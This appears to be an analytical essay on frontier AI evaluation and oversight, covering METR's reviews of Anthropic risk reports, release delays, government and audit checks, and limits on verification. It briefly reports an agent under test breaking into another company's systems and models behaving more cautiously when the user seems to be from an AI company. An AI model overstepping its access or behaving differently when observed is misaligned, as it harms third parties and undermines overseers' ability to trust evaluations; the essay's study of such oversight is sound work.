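Few testers publish what an evaluation costs, but the human labour behind the tasks gives some idea. For HCAST, a collection of 189 tasks that METR released in 2025, skilled people spent more than 1,500 hours on 563 timed attempts. If each attempt took 27 hours, the same number would take about 15,200 hours. At $100 an hour, the cost would rise from about $150,000 to $1.5 million. If tasks kept pace with a 3.6-month doubling, the labour per attempt would grow about tenfold each year.

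Testers can avoid some of this by timing fewer people or estimating the times instead. Cotra notes that METR already relies more on estimates for its long tasks, which is one reason the results are less precise. Testers can also reuse a task on many models until the models master it, but they will do so sooner if progress is faster.

### Reviews that arrive after the release

Anthropic also publishes risk reports on its models, and METR reviews parts of them. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence.

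METR agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Some of the evidence that the release was safe therefore came from the release itself. Waiting longer beforehand could not have produced that evidence, but if the model had been dangerous, people would have found out through a catastrophe.

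The August report covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that catastrophic risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because their reassurance depends mainly on limited capabilities, it will stop holding as the models become more capable.

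A review's findings may go out of date quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, time horizons roughly double in that period. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A warning that takes four months to confirm is of limited use in deciding whether to release the next model.

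The reviews differed greatly in depth. Jurkovic and colleagues described theirs as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The company shared far more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take more of METR's assessment on trust, although it was better informed.

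METR could not hold back a model in any of these cases, but developers sometimes wait voluntarily. In August 2026, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed a model release, citing a safety review. OpenAI had also said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, because an agent it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. An incident like that raises a company's estimates of p and R, so the formula would predict a longer wait. The delay is weaker evidence that developers wait when nothing has gone wrong.

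### Which checks can stop a release

A June 2026 executive order asked for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about 21 working days, twice what METR had for Mythos 5.1. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so it gives the government no power to block a release.

The US Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The analysis concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. But developers can't easily prepare for such a system if nobody has published the standard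 for approval.

In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to monitor risks and bring in outside auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

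The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm could help design a company's safety controls and then assess them, or agree to an audit scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the 737 MAX case shows the concern is reasonable.

Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in the newsletter Transformer, describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. It would also make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties through unintended actions. This liability would raise R in the formula, and the government could block a dangerous model even if its developer still preferred to release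 it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, during which time horizons would double five times at the current rate.

| Check | Status in December 2026 | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Government access up to 30 days early | Voluntary | No |
| Export controls | In force, used in June | Yes, and they can also force a withdrawal |
| Auditors and safety teams under the accord | Voluntary, due by 31 December | Only if the company chooses to act on the findings |
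| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if it becomes law |

Some states have acted on their own. In July, Illinois passed a law that requires auditors to check whether companies keep their own promises (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*). A bill in Massachusetts would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. The Illinois audits resemble verification without validation, since a company that promises little can pass easily.

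### Whether there are enough auditors

Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to staff a regime as demanding as the Massachusetts one. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of those skills, says very few people can answer the technical questions and the related ones about corporate governance. Two members of Congress are drafting a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until enough independent organisations exist.

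The size of the shortage depends on how thorough the audits have to be. METR has six people embedded at Anthropic. If six companies each needed three evaluations a year, and each evaluation took six people three months, 27 full-time evaluators could do the work. That is a small number, although AI companies would be competing to hire the same people.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants much larger audit teams. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Chiodo's view that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Under that rule, the number of auditors would have to grow with the companies. The field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, so nobody can yet say which estimate is more accurate.

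More auditors wouldn't solve every problem. Researchers at the non-profit Transluce found that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An auditor who works at a company's office, on its systems, might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public gets.

Auditors may also become less critical of people they see every day. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law quoted by Krywko, calls embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. METR also employs its own staff, whereas Boeing employed the people who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA. But evaluators who want to be invited back still have a reason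 to stay on good terms with the company, and only a rule that guarantees access would remove that reason.

### Three predictions about scarce checking

Catalini and colleagues argue that the value people get from AI can't grow faster than their capacity to verify its output, however much it produces. If they are right and checking stays slow and scarce, finished work is likely to pile up awaiting review, and firms are likely to pay more for people who can check it.

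The same paper also contains the opposite prediction about releases, that firms will deploy unchecked output because others bear much of the loss. The two predictions are compatible, because the amount of AI output could soar while the useful part stays limited. *AI Debt* (2026) describes how this might work in offices, courts and schools. Someone who sends out AI-written work without checking it saves time, and the judge, teacher, client or colleague who receives it has to find the errors. The article compares this to a debt that someone other than the borrower often repays. If an employee saves an hour by sending an unchecked memo to 12 colleagues, and each spends ten minutes sorting out its mistakes, the firm loses two hours to save one, though the employee still gains an hour.

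The article proposes giving recipients rights against the sender and setting rules for when work counts as finished. Such rules would work best inside an organisation, where the same manager pays for the sender's and the recipient's time. A court can penalise a lawyer for invented citations, but a member of the public who receives a misleading answer may not notice.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put less weight on checking alone. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. A hospital has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and settle who is responsible before it can rely on a new system, even if the system's answers are easy to check. They also expect checkability to matter, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's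 performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, hiring more checkers would speed up adoption less than Catalini and colleagues' theory implies.

Some evidence supports each prediction. Code reviews take much longer at companies that use AI heavily, which fits the prediction that checking will limit the pace. The same companies merge more changes without review, which fits the prediction that firms will skip checking. Few chip verification teams have integrated AI broadly, partly because it is hard to fit into their existing tools, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect, but also because the teams don't fully trust the results.

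Releases of frontier models fit the second prediction best, since developers have released models when outside reviewers considered the published evidence inadequate. But the reviewers thought the risk was low, so the developers may have lost little by not waiting. A clearer test would be a model that reviewers thought might be dangerous, with a check available that would take several months.

Fields where checking is easy and reliable could help distinguish the first prediction from the third. If checking is the main limit, AI should spread quickly in those fields. It did in mathematics, where a computer can check formal proofs, but mathematicians can use a new proof without reorganising a large institution. In breast cancer screening, the Swedish trial has already provided strong evidence that AI support works, so if screening programmes elsewhere still take many years to adopt it, a shortage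 of checking will explain little of the delay.
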